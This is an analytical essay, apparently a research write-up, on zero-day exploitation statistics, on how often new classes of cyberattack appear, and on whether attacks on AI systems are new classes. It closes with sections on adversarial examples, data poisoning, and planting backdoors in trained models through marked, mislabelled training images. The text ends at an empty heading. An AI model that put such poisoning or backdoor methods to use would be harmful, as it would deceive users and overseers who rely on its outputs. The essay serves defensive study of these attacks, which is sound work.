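Project Zero, the Google team where Jann Horn worked when he found Spectre and Meltdown, began tracking zero-days in mid-2014. Maddie Stone, a researcher on the team, wrote its reviews of 2019, 2020 and 2021. She sorted each year's cases by product and type of flaw and compared them with what was already public. Other Google researchers later took over the work.

| Year | Zero-days reviewed | How familiar they were |
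|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 63 per cent were memory corruption |
| 2020 | 24 | 6 were closely related to disclosed flaws |
| 2021 | 58 | 39 were memory corruption; 2 stood out as novel |
| 2022 | 41 | 17 were variants of known flaws |
| 2025 | 90 | About 35 per cent were memory-safety flaws |

These totals do not form a single series. Project Zero counted only attacks on the kinds of product it researched. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range since 2021 at 60 to 100 zero-days a year, but the earlier review of 2022 counted 41, so the newer count must include attacks that the earlier reviews left out. Google also revises its totals. Stone analysed 58 zero-days from 2021, but Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 69 for that year.

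Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to already disclosed flaws. Some attackers had to change only a line or two of code to produce a new working exploit. Between 2018 and 2020, one group attacked Internet Explorer with four zero-days of the same type, using the same method each time. Microsoft's incomplete fixes helped make this possible. Stone doubted that attackers had exploited one of the six related flaws, in Firefox, but included it because the official notice listed it as exploited.

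The share of variants had risen from 25 to 41 per cent by 2022. Eight of the 17 variants that year resembled zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. Google suggests several reasons for the rise, including less thorough fixes and defenders getting better at recognising variants.

Google calls a flaw a "variant" only if it is closely related to a particular flaw that was already disclosed. The 24 zero-days from 2022 that Google did not call variants can therefore still belong to existing classes of attack. For example, an ordinary buffer overflow in a program that nobody had attacked before would not count as a variant.

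In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone reports that only two of the 58 zero-days stood out to her team as novel. She classed 39 of the 58 as memory corruption, and 31 of those belonged to four well-known types. The most common of these types, with 17 cases, was the use of memory after the program had released it.

Memory flaws made up a much smaller share in 2025, but attackers had not replaced them with anything new. Nearly half of that year's zero-days affected business software and equipment, where attackers often used command injection or bypassed login checks. Charrier and colleagues describe the year's flaws as known problems that remain widespread. The difference in scope may explain part of the drop in memory flaws' share.

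### The two exceptions

Both of the novel zero-days from 2021 were used in FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through iMessage that worked without the victim clicking on anything. FORCEDENTRY was part of Pegasus, spyware sold by the company NSO.

One of the two began with an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it. The flaw was in Apple's code for reading an image format. The format allows simple logical operations on parts of an image, and the attackers combined more than 70,000 commands for these operations into a small working computer inside the image decoder, then ran the next stage of the attack on that computer. Although Stone calls the flaw a classic one, two Google researchers who analysed the exploit ranked it among the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

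The idea is close to Shacham's gadgets, with image operations in place of instruction sequences. Perhaps nobody had built a computer out of an image decoder before, but the attack still needed the overflow. The usual defences against memory corruption apply to it, so it fails the defence test and belongs at most in the loose count.

The other zero-day let the attackers escape a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do once an attacker controls it. Attackers usually escape by corrupting memory, but these attackers used only logic errors, which are mistakes in the rules a program follows. Preventing memory corruption would not have stopped them. The attack was rare, but it did not start a new class. Stone describes it as one of the few such escapes seen in real attacks, so it was not the first, and programmers already knew to fix a logic error by correcting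 the faulty rule.

### How much 58 cases can show

Two of the 58 zero-days, or 3.4 per cent, were novel. If the 58 were a random sample of all zero-days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of novel ones would run from about 0.4 to 12 per cent. A sample this size would contain two or fewer novel cases only about one time in 40 if the true share were 12 per cent, and two or more about as rarely if it were 0.4 per cent.

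That calculation uses Stone's informal standard of novelty. Under the stricter definition of a new class, the result is zero of 58, though the true share could be small rather than zero. If one zero-day in 20 belonged to a new class, the chance of seeing none in 58 would be 0.95 to the power of 58, or about 5 per cent. The data therefore give an upper bound on the share of about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a year with 58 zero-days, that would allow about three from new classes, so the bound does little to narrow the estimate of the yearly rate.

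The calculation also treats the zero-days as independent cases, which they are not. Attackers used the two FORCEDENTRY exploits together, and used five flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server in only two campaigns. If the 58 zero-days came from, say, 40 separate attacks, finding no new class would give an upper bound of about 7 per cent.

In most cases, Stone could examine the flaw but not how attackers had exploited it, because only five of the 58 flaws had a publicly available exploit sample. An advance like return-oriented programming, which was a new way to use old flaws, could therefore have gone unnoticed in many of the other cases. Researchers did have private samples or technical descriptions for some of them, including FORCEDENTRY. But if they could have judged only five exploits, finding no new technique would be compatible with a true share of new techniques as high as 45 per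 cent.

### What the reviews miss

None of these bounds accounts for the sample not being random. Google counts a zero-day only if someone detects the attack and makes it public. In her review of 2019, Stone judged detection too poor and too biased to support significant conclusions about attackers. Two organisations had found more than half of that year's 20 cases. Eleven cases affected Microsoft products and only three affected phones. Stone thought the most likely reason was that defenders had spent much longer building detection tools for Windows.

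The record also depends on what vendors disclose. Apple and Google's Android team began labelling exploited flaws in their security notices around the start of 2021. Stone estimates that without those labels, the public would probably not have known about 12 of the 58 zero-days. She also knew of no zero-day attacks on processors or cloud services in more than seven years of tracking. The record therefore contains no case of transient execution, one of the few classes in the strict count.

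Detectors are also better at finding familiar types of flaw. Memory corruption looks much the same from one decade to the next, while a logic error depends on the design of a particular program. Stone asked in two reviews whether attackers kept using the same types of flaw or defenders could only detect those types. Public research suggested to her that old types still work most of the time, but she would have expected a few more surprises.

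An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 zero-day attacks belong to new classes, and that defenders detect half of the familiar attacks but only a tenth of the new ones. They would detect 475 familiar attacks and five new ones. New classes would seem to account for about 1 per cent of attacks, although their true share was 5 per cent.

Other biases overstate how often attacks are new. Zero-day attacks are more inventive on average than attacks in general, since many attackers get in with stolen passwords or published exploits. Researchers are also more likely to write about an exploit as remarkable as FORCEDENTRY than about another routine memory flaw.

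Even a perfect record of attacks would show only what attackers chose to do. The group that attacked Internet Explorer four times had no reason to invent anything while its old method kept working. A low share of new classes may therefore mean that attackers rarely need them, rather than that they can't find them. A defence that closed off the old methods would give attackers more reason to look for new ones.

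### Signs of adaptation in 2025

By 2025 some old methods had become harder to use, and attackers had begun to change their behaviour. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of zero-days, after dominating in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think stronger browser defences are working, but say attackers may also have become better at hiding.

The number of zero-days on phones rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Part of the increase reflects stronger defences, because several attacks needed three or more vulnerabilities to succeed. Researchers also recovered more complete attacks, which raised the count without any change in what attackers did.

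Charrier and colleagues report that attackers, particularly companies selling surveillance tools, found novel ways round newly added security boundaries. The examples they describe in detail are new routes to familiar flaws. All the browser sandbox escapes they analysed from that year exploited something beneath the sandbox, such as the operating system or the software that runs the graphics chip, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

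Of these escapes, the closest to a new class exploited the part of Android that runs apps. Charrier and colleagues write that the type of flaw and the route to it "may be new publicly", though they had seen attackers use the same route before with a different kind of flaw. The underlying mistake was using memory after its release, the most common type in 2021. If this case counted as new, it would be one of 90, or about 1 per cent.

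Some attackers had simplified their methods instead. Charrier and colleagues examined malicious image files that used a single memory flaw in a Samsung image-reading library to reach all the pictures and videos on a victim's phone. Samsung had not built control-flow integrity into the library, so the attackers could use jump-oriented programming, the variant of code reuse that researchers named in 2011. Google had not confirmed that this flaw was a zero-day, but two confirmed zero-days from 2025 could be exploited under the same conditions.

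### More attacks in 2026, mostly by known means

AI models now search for flaws on a scale people could not match, so one might expect them to find new classes of attack if many remain undiscovered. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI has measurably changed how fast people find vulnerabilities and which types they find. Greig's *Google* (2026), an article about the same research, reports that the number of vulnerabilities made public each month doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740.

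Much of the increase in attacks came from flaws that were already public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. The monthly average for zero-days rose only from eight to 11, though August had 22. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI work out a flaw from its published fix than to search for an unknown one.

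The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view of the attacks that followed in autumn. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the agency saw a marked rise from September as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is useful evidence against a sudden wave of new attack classes, although it covers only a few months and only the attacks the agency knew about.

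### What AI-led searches have found

The most consequential AI-assisted discovery of the autumn was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70 per cent of websites use. The flaws let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that officials from the US to Japan urged companies to install the fix when it came out on 21 October. Some sites, including parts of Wikipedia, went offline until they had installed it.

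The flaws were severe but of an old type. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, one of the security companies that found them, begins with a related attack that the researcher Stefan Esser disclosed in 2004. Someone reported a seemingly harmless memory problem to PHP's developers in 2020, and auditors found it again in 2024, but it stayed unrepaired because nobody showed that an attacker could exploit it. In 2026 Calif used an AI model to look for flaws related to Esser's work and had a first result within days. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and says another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently.

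In 2026, researchers turned a known nuisance into a working attack. Wiz said this took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", as quoted by Sabin. Turning old errors into attacks may be a greater practical threat than a new class of attack would be, because many programs contain old errors that their developers have judged too hard to exploit.

A flaw in UEFI, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on, is easier to classify because it is a buffer overflow, dating from 2008. It let an attacker on the same network run code on a machine while it started up, and Google's researchers used it to get past Secure Boot, which is meant to let only approved software start. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that a Google team found the flaw with Gemini models in May and that an Anthropic model found it separately in September.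 The code had had no designated maintainer since 2023, and researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024.

AI may still change which old flaws people find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed criminals had developed with AI. It bypassed the second step of a two-step login, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The exploit worked because a programmer had written an exception into the software, wrongly assuming it was safe. Conventional scanners tend to miss such logic errors because nothing crashes, while language models can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. If unknown classes of attack are hidden among logic errors, AI-led searches are more likely to find them than older tools were.

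Among the ordinary software findings, HTTP/2 Bomb comes closest to a new technique. The Hacker News (2026) included it in a June list of discoveries connected with OpenAI's security work, most of which were familiar types of flaw. It can knock out web servers made by several developers, which suggests a weakness in a shared design rather than one programmer's mistake. It qualifies for the loose count because it has a new name. But knocking out a server is an old kind of attack, and there is no sign so far that stopping this version required a new kind of defence.

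### The attack on HAWK

The best evidence that AI can find what experts have overlooked comes from cryptography. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would withstand quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run.

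Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, each of which doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits removes far more than half of the protection. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack had no victims.

The attack defeated an assumption about HAWK's strength, and it may well have had no precedent. The argument that it needed a new kind of defence is weaker, because cryptographers have long responded to such results by using larger keys or abandoning the scheme, and HAWK's designers abandoned theirs. The case for calling the attack a new class would be stronger if the same method broke other schemes that cryptographers had considered safe.

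| Finding | Effect | Closest older class | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Control of a web server | Memory-limit attack from 2004 | None |
| UEFI flaw | Control of a computer as it starts | Buffer overflow | None |
| Two-step login bypass | Entry with only a password | Faulty identity check | None |
| HTTP/2 Bomb | Web server stops responding | Denial of service | Loose |
| Attack on HAWK | Weaker protection against forged signatures | Mathematical attack on a cipher or signature scheme | At most loose |

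None of these findings reaches the middle or strict count, perhaps partly because of how people direct the searches. Calif found the PHP flaws by asking about an attack from 2004, after other groups had examined PHP with AI and missed them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with a tool that primes a model with more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. A model used this way is likely to find more flaws like those it has been shown. For the HAWK result, by contrast, the model had to find a weakness in a mathematical design that had no known flaw of that size.

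## Estimating the rate from the historical record

Seventeen kinds of attack published since 1972 could reasonably be called new classes. Five pass all three tests, which is about one every 11 years. Another eight pass the assumption and defence tests but had a published precedent. Including them raises the rate to about one every four years.

### The candidates

The oldest candidate is the buffer overflow. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) traces it to a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. One system did not properly check the addresses it was copying data between, so a user could insert code into the supervising program and take control of the machine. The attack has no known precedent, but it fails the defence test because Burroughs computers of the 1960s could already detect an invalid position in a list and refused to run anything marked as data.

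The same study warned that an attacker might send a computer's operators rigged updates that looked genuine. Supply-chain attacks therefore date from 1972 at the latest. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) added a version that hides in a compiler, but the two count as one class.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, was the first to describe covert channels. Designers knew how to stop a program from passing data directly to an outsider, but Lampson pointed out that it could still signal to another program by varying its load on the computer, or hide information in the bill for its services. He proposed controlling everything a program could vary in this way, though he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

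#### Attacks on cryptographic devices

Three candidates from the 1990s recover secret keys by watching or disturbing a device while it uses them. In a timing attack, the attacker times many operations and works out which key would explain the measurements. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* acknowledged that people already knew timing could leak data. It was surprising that timing could reveal the whole key, because intuition suggested that only a little information would leak. Kocher's preferred defence disguises each message with a random number before the device processes it, so the attacker doesn't know what the device is processing.

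In a fault attack, the attacker learns a secret from a device's errors. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* that one incorrect signature could be enough to break a common version of the RSA cryptosystem. Breaking another scheme took about 10,000 faulty runs. Randal credits Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn with briefly mentioning, at around the same time, that attackers could cause errors in smart cards by disturbing their power or clock signal. Calculating the key from the resulting wrong answer, the other half of the attack, appears to have been new. Devices now had to check their results before releasing them.

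Power analysis infers a device's secrets from its electricity consumption instead of its timing. Making every operation take the same time does not prevent the attack, because the power still varies. Kocher (1998) announced the technique that June and reported that every smart card his company had tested was vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun write in *Differential Power Analysis* that designers had often assumed devices would handle secrets in a closed environment. The attack fails the precedent test because Kocher's timing paper had already named power consumption as a possible leak.

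#### Attacks on programs, websites and memory

Some printing functions take a template that specifies how to display data. A format string attack exploits a program that mistakenly uses the attacker's text as the template. Instructions in that text can make the program read or change its own memory. *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) dates the first public post about exploiting this flaw to September 1999.

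A 1998 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* described SQL injection, which does the same kind of thing to database queries. An advisory from the CERT Coordination Center made cross-site scripting widely known in 2000. All three are forms of injection, which attackers were already using against operating systems, and the same kind of defence stops them all, so they count as new classes only in a loose sense.

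Cross-site request forgery, which Peter Watkins named in a 2001 mailing-list post, has a better claim to being a new class of attack. Websites assumed that a request from a logged-in user's browser was one the user meant to send. To ensure this, they had to add a secret value to their pages and check that each request included it. The precedent is the "confused deputy" that Norm Hardy described in 1988, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

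Rowhammer is a way for a program to change memory it has no permission to write. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells could flip bits in the rows beside it. Memory makers already knew about such interference as a reliability problem, and earlier fault attacks had shown that attackers could exploit errors. Rowhammer combined the two without physical tampering. Defenders responded with memory that refreshes the neighbouring rows more often.

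#### The dated table

The table also includes two candidates from AI. Adversarial examples, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated on images in 2013, are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Prompt injection became public in 2022. Their grades are provisional, while the remaining entries keep the grades from their case histories.

| Candidate | First public source | Closest precedent | Count |
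|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Air Force planning study, 1972 | None known | Loose |
| Tampering with trusted software, including compilers | Air Force planning study, 1972; Karger and Schell, 1974 | None known | Strict |
| Covert channels | Lampson, 1973 | None known | Strict |
| Timing attacks | Kocher, 1995 | Covert channels | Middle |
| Fault attacks | Boneh and colleagues, 1996 | Disturbing smart cards | Strict |
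| Code reuse | Solar Designer, 1997 | Buffer overflow | Strict |
| Power analysis | Kocher, 1998 | Timing attacks | Middle |
| SQL injection | *Phrack*, 1998 | Operating-system command injection | Loose |
| Format strings | Mailing-list post, 1999 | Command injection | Loose |
| Cross-site scripting | CERT advisory, 2000 | Command injection | Loose |
| Cross-site request forgery | Watkins, 2001 | Confused deputy | Middle |
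| Arbitrary computation from reused code | Shacham, 2007 | Code reuse | Middle |
| JIT spraying | Blazakis, 2010 | Filling memory with instructions | Middle |
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Evading spam filters | Middle, provisional |
| Rowhammer | Kim and colleagues, 2014 | Fault attacks | Middle |
| Transient execution | Fogh, 2017 | Cache timing attacks | Strict |
| Prompt injection | Public demonstrations, 2022 | SQL injection | Middle, provisional |

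The counts are cumulative: five strict, 13 middle and 17 loose.

### From a count to a rate

The simplest model for rare events is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and at a constant average rate. The estimated rate is the count divided by the number of years. The strict count gives 5 ÷ 54, or 0.093 new classes a year.

In this model, the chance of at least one new class in *t* years is 1 − exp(−rate × *t*). At the strict rate, an average of 0.46 new classes appear in five years, which gives a 37 per cent chance of at least one. Over ten years, the chance rises to 60 per cent for the strict count and 91 per cent for the middle count.

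A count as small as five could easily have been higher or lower by luck. The exact 95 per cent Poisson interval, the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from 1.6 to 11.7 classes in 54 years. If the true average were 1.6, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing five or more, and if it were 11.7, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer.

| Count | Classes in 54 years | Rate per year (95% interval) | Chance of at least one in five years (95% interval) |
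|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.22) | 37% (14% to 66%) |
| Middle | 13 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 70% (47% to 87%) |
| Loose | 17 | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.50) | 79% (60% to 92%) |

Changing the definition can move the estimate more than sampling error does. The middle definition gives a count of 13, which is above the strict interval's upper end of 11.7, so someone who trusted the strict interval would rule out the middle definition's rate.

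The loose count is also a minimum, because the table leaves out most named variants. The case histories and the findings from 2026 supply eight more:

- Thompson's compiler
- jump-oriented programming
- counterfeit object-oriented programming
- coroutine frame-oriented programming
- dependency confusion
- self-spreading packages
- invented package names
- HTTP/2 Bomb

Adding them brings the loose count to 25, five times the strict count, and the five-year chance to 90 per cent. Counting the many named variants of Spectre and Meltdown would raise both figures further.

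People who accept the strict definition can also disagree about how to apply it. Someone who thinks fault attacks and transient execution had adequate precedents would count three classes, which gives a 24 per cent chance of at least one new class in five years. Someone who adds adversarial examples and prompt injection to the original five would count seven, which raises the chance to 48 per cent. Sampling error still matters, particularly for the strict count, whose interval runs from unlikely to probable.

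The period begins in 1972 because the earliest entries date from that year. This guarantees an event at the start, which biases the estimate slightly upward. Leaving out the strict entry from 1972 lowers the five-year chance from 37 to 31 per cent.

### Bursts and long gaps

New classes don't seem to have appeared at a constant rate. In the middle count, no new class appears between covert channels in 1973 and timing attacks in 1995. If the 13 classes had appeared at random times over the 54 years, the chance of a gap that long anywhere in the record would be about 2 per cent. Then eight of the 17 candidates appeared in the seven years from 1995 to 2001.

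People noticed the burst while it was happening. Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* (June 1998) that new kinds of attack on the details of cryptographic systems had begun to appear "in the last few years".

The record shows no sign of a steady rise or fall in the rate. The Laplace test, which checks whether events tend to fall early or late in a period, gives a score of 0.5 for the middle count. A score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would suggest a trend. But the test can miss bursts in the middle of a period, and Ozment warns against relying on it when one discovery can lead to another.

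#### Why new classes might cluster

New platforms explain part of the pattern. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery all followed the growth of the web, within about three years of one another. Smart cards gave attackers a reason to study devices that hold secret keys, and cloud computing put strangers' programs on the same processor, which made leaks between programs more serious. Language models may be producing a similar cluster now, but a single entry from 2022 is not enough to tell.

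New defences may also prompt new attacks. Roemer and colleagues describe code reuse as attackers' response to defences against inserted code. Shacham extended code reuse as vendors were adopting W⊕X, and JIT spraying appeared after they had combined W⊕X with address randomisation. But transient execution attacks followed advances in research rather than a new defence.

Ozment found similar clustering in individual flaws. He studied eight years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system, and attributed the clusters to new types of flaw, new places to look and new tools. Researchers reported nine format string flaws within a year of the first public post about exploiting them. They also found nine flaws in a year in CVS, a program for managing source code, after five years with none reported. A testing tool released in 2002 uncovered at least four flaws of at least two types.

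Ozment also used a runs test, which checks whether flaws of the same type follow one another more or less often than they would by chance. Six of his 17 types failed the test, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Format string flaws passed even though they were clearly discovered in a burst, perhaps because Ozment had already merged closely related discoveries. His data cover individual flaws rather than classes of attack, but one new class could plausibly lead researchers to another in the same way. For example, power analysis came from the researcher who had published the timing attack.

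#### What clustering does to the forecast

When discoveries cluster, an average rate overstates the chance of at least one in a typical period, because some periods have several and others have none. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all five-year periods are quiet, with 0.05 new classes a year, and half are busy, with 0.43. The average is 0.24 a year, as in the middle count. The chance of at least one new class is 22 per cent in a quiet period and 88 per cent in a busy one, which averages 55 per cent. A constant rate of 0.24 would give 70 per cent.

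The actual record is closer to the simple model. Of the 11 five-year periods from 1972 to 2026, seven (64 per cent) have at least one entry in the middle count, and four (36 per cent) have at least one strict entry. The Poisson estimates were 70 and 37 per cent. Some of this agreement is expected, because the estimates were calculated from the same dates.

The middle rate also holds if both the long gap and the burst are left out. Six classes entered the middle count in the 25 years after 2001, which again gives a five-year chance of 70 per cent. Only one class entered the strict count in that period, which gives 18 per cent. The strict estimate therefore depends much more on whether the 1970s and 1990s are a good guide to the present.

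The long-run averages are most useful to someone who doesn't know whether the coming years will be quiet or busy. Someone who expects a new platform to spread, or a major defence to come into wide use, has a reason to estimate a higher rate.

### Hindsight, secrecy and recent cases

A date in the table can mislead readers about when people understood an attack. The planning study described buffer overflows in 1972. Bellovin (2007) dates the first very visible exploit to November 1988, when Robert T. Morris's worm spread across the internet. Many programmers learned how serious these flaws were only in 1996, from a tutorial by someone using the name Aleph One. Buffer overflows could therefore belong to the start of the record, the long gap or the burst of the 1990s.

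Shostack blames this delay on secrecy and thinks earlier open discussion would have produced defences before the internet became widespread. One commenter on his post replied that Aleph One's tutorial also led to many more attacks, so better defences might have been a response to the attacks rather than to the tutorial. Another doubted that there had been a secret, since people had written about overflows after the 1988 worm. He thought few people had bothered to develop the technique.

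Hindsight makes early remarks look more important than they did at the time. According to the history site Multicians, the 1974 Multics report covered the compiler trap door "in a few lines", and the trap door became famous only after Thompson's lecture ten years later. Historians who know how an attack turned out can search old papers for anything that resembles it. The precedents they find tend to push dates back and lower grades, because a precedent can move a class from the strict count to the middle one. Hindsight also favours attacks that became important. A new mechanism published in 1980 that nobody used is probably missing from the table.

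The record also omits secret discoveries. British intelligence used a side channel in 1956, about four decades before researchers published side-channel attacks on cryptographic devices. Discoveries that stay secret lower the count, while those that later become public are only misdated. If there were one secret class meeting the strict definition for every published one, the true count would be ten and the chance of a new class within five years would be 60 per cent. Defenders would not necessarily face the secret attacks, however, if their discoverers rarely used them.

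Too little time has passed to settle the grade of every recent case. Stopping the count five years early is one way to allow for this. It leaves five strict classes in 49 years and raises the chance of a new strict class within five years only from 37 to 40 per cent. The middle estimate barely changes, because removing prompt injection from the count almost exactly offsets the shorter period.

The table's yearly rate also doesn't account for changes in the amount of research. It treats 1975 and 2025 alike, although far more people now search for attacks and AI models search alongside them. Ozment had no reliable way to adjust his figures for how hard people were looking either, and he warned that a new type of flaw or a new tool could quickly make such estimates obsolete.

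### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. A survey of rainforest insects usually finds the common species and misses many of the rare ones. The number of species found only once helps them estimate how many remain undiscovered.

The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War.

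Suppose someone catches 20 moths: eight of one species, five of another, three of a third, two of a fourth, and one each of two more. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 2 ÷ 20, or 10 per cent. This is because any of the 20 moths could have been the last one caught, and only the two that are the sole members of their species in the sample would have been new at that point.

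*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Each input corresponds to a moth, and the path it takes through the program can serve as its species. Böhme's approach gives a figure for how confident a tester can be that a program is safe when fuzzing finds no vulnerability. Earlier researchers had argued that even a year of such fuzzing gave no measurable confidence.

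*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. An input that exposed an error would be of a new kind, so the chance of finding an error can't exceed the chance of finding a new kind of input. If 50 paths had each appeared only once in a million inputs, the bound would be one in 20,000.

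Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, using a popular fuzzer for a total of 8.2 months. The fuzzer built on inputs that had produced new program behavior, so its sampling was not random. Even so, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

The method is hard to apply to the history of attacks. The dated table lists each class once, regardless of how often attackers used it, so it cannot supply the numbers the method needs. A record of individual attacks, such as Google's list of zero-days, could supply them, but it contains only detected attacks.

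The larger problem is that attackers choose what to do next. Böhme's bound applies to the next input from the same fuzzer on the same program, but an attacker can use a different tool, or study the code and construct an input that the fuzzer would almost never produce.

Suppose a company's filter has logged 10,000 attacks, and three kinds appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is 0.03 per cent. This may be accurate on an ordinary day, when most attackers are repeating what has worked elsewhere. It could be too low if the filter blocks every kind in the log, because attackers then have a reason to look for a new one, and whoever finds it can use it for the next thousand attacks.

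## Whether attacks on AI systems are new classes

Developers of a machine-learning system supply examples and a training method instead of writing its rules line by line. Training sets the parameters, the numbers that determine how the finished model responds to an input. An attacker can target the examples, the parameters or the inputs. Most published attacks on AI systems resemble an older attack outside AI, so their grades depend largely on whether the defence against the older attack still works.

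### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier assigns them to the wrong category. In an image, the alterations can be too faint for a person to notice.

A simple classifier shows why such small changes can work. Suppose, with invented figures, that it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and checks whether the total is above zero. Changing every pixel's brightness by 0.02, up or down at random, typically moves the total by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way, moving it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as far.

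Neural networks are more complicated, but someone who has the parameters can still calculate how the output would respond to a change in each pixel. Two groups independently published attacks based on this calculation in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). One of the groups, Szegedy and colleagues, attacked networks that classify images and coined the term "adversarial examples". Later researchers attacked models whose parameters they could not see, often by preparing an example on their own model and relying on it to fool the target too.

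The 2013 attacks had a close precedent in 2004, when Dalvi et al. and Lowd and Meek described adversarial examples for spam filters that add up weighted evidence, much like the simple classifier above. Anyone building a neural network in 2012 could have read that work and tested for the same weakness, so the attack does not belong in the strict count. One could object that the spam research gave no reason to expect an invisible change to fool a network that was otherwise good at recognising images.

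The other two tests are easier to apply. Users of classifiers had assumed that a model that was accurate on ordinary inputs would treat nearly identical inputs alike, and the attack disproved this. Developers also had no faulty line of code to fix, so researchers had to develop new defences. In adversarial training, developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. In randomised smoothing, they run the model on many noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer.

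Criminals have made less use of the discovery than researchers have, and in two reported cases they relied on disguise, which is far older than machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring, without the calculations that were new in 2013. According to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

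### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning changes what a model learns. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a system that learned patterns from suspicious network traffic to recognise computer worms. Researchers showed that an attacker could make those patterns useless by sending the system traffic with misleading features. In 2008, another group added long runs of ordinary words to spam, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate email.

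The most similar older attack is supply-chain tampering, in which the attacker also corrupts something that developers trust. Some of the old defences still work. For example, a dataset's publisher can provide a cryptographic code calculated from the data, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can check that nobody has altered it. But this would not have helped against the 2006 attack, because the attacker did not need to alter any records. The system was designed to learn from hostile traffic, and it accurately recorded what the attacker sent. Defenders needed ways to judge whether genuine records were misleading, such as testing whether a training example made the model less accurate and discarding it if it did.

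Poisoning therefore passes the defence test but fails the precedent test, so it belongs in the middle count. Vassilev and colleagues list a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, as an early instance of attacks that use adversarial examples. The paper is about an adversary who corrupts the examples given to a learning program, so it is a closer precedent for poisoning.

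In 2017, Gu and colleagues published a poisoning attack that plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The finished model works normally except on images with the mark, which it misclassifies. This combines poisoning with the kind of trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics. As with Thompson's compiler, reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Some defenders now examine the finished model for signs of a hidden trigger, which is arguably a new kind of defence, but many of the other defences extend those against ordinary poisoning.

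### Copying models and exposing training data

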